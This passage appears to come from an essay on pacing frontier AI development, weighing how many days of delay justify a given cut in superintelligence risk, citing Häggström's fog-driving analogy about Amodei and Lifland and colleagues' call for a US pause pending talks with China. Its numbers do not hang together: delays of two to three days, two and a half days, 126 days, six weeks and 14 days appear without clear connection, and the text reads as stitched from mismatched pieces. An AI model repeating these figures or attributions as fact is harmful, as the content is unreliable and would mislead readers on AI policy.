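The estimated delay of two to three days would also do little harm. Even counting only people alive now, postponing a superintelligence by two and a half days is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.005 percentage points. For a postponement of 126 days, the threshold is about a quarter of a point. Six weeks of extra work on security and alignment could plausibly achieve the smaller reduction, if Anthropic would not have done that work anyway, but this might still be far too small for the problem.

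Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this one is. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be suggesting slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed that figure to 85. He still wants the driver to stop.

The time needed depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland and his colleagues think that making it very small will take many years. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States might gain much of the time it needs by itself if Amodei is right, but would need an agreement with China if Lifland and his colleagues are right. Lifland and his colleagues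 would have the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious. It would resume only if the talks failed, and then go as slowly as it could without losing the lead.
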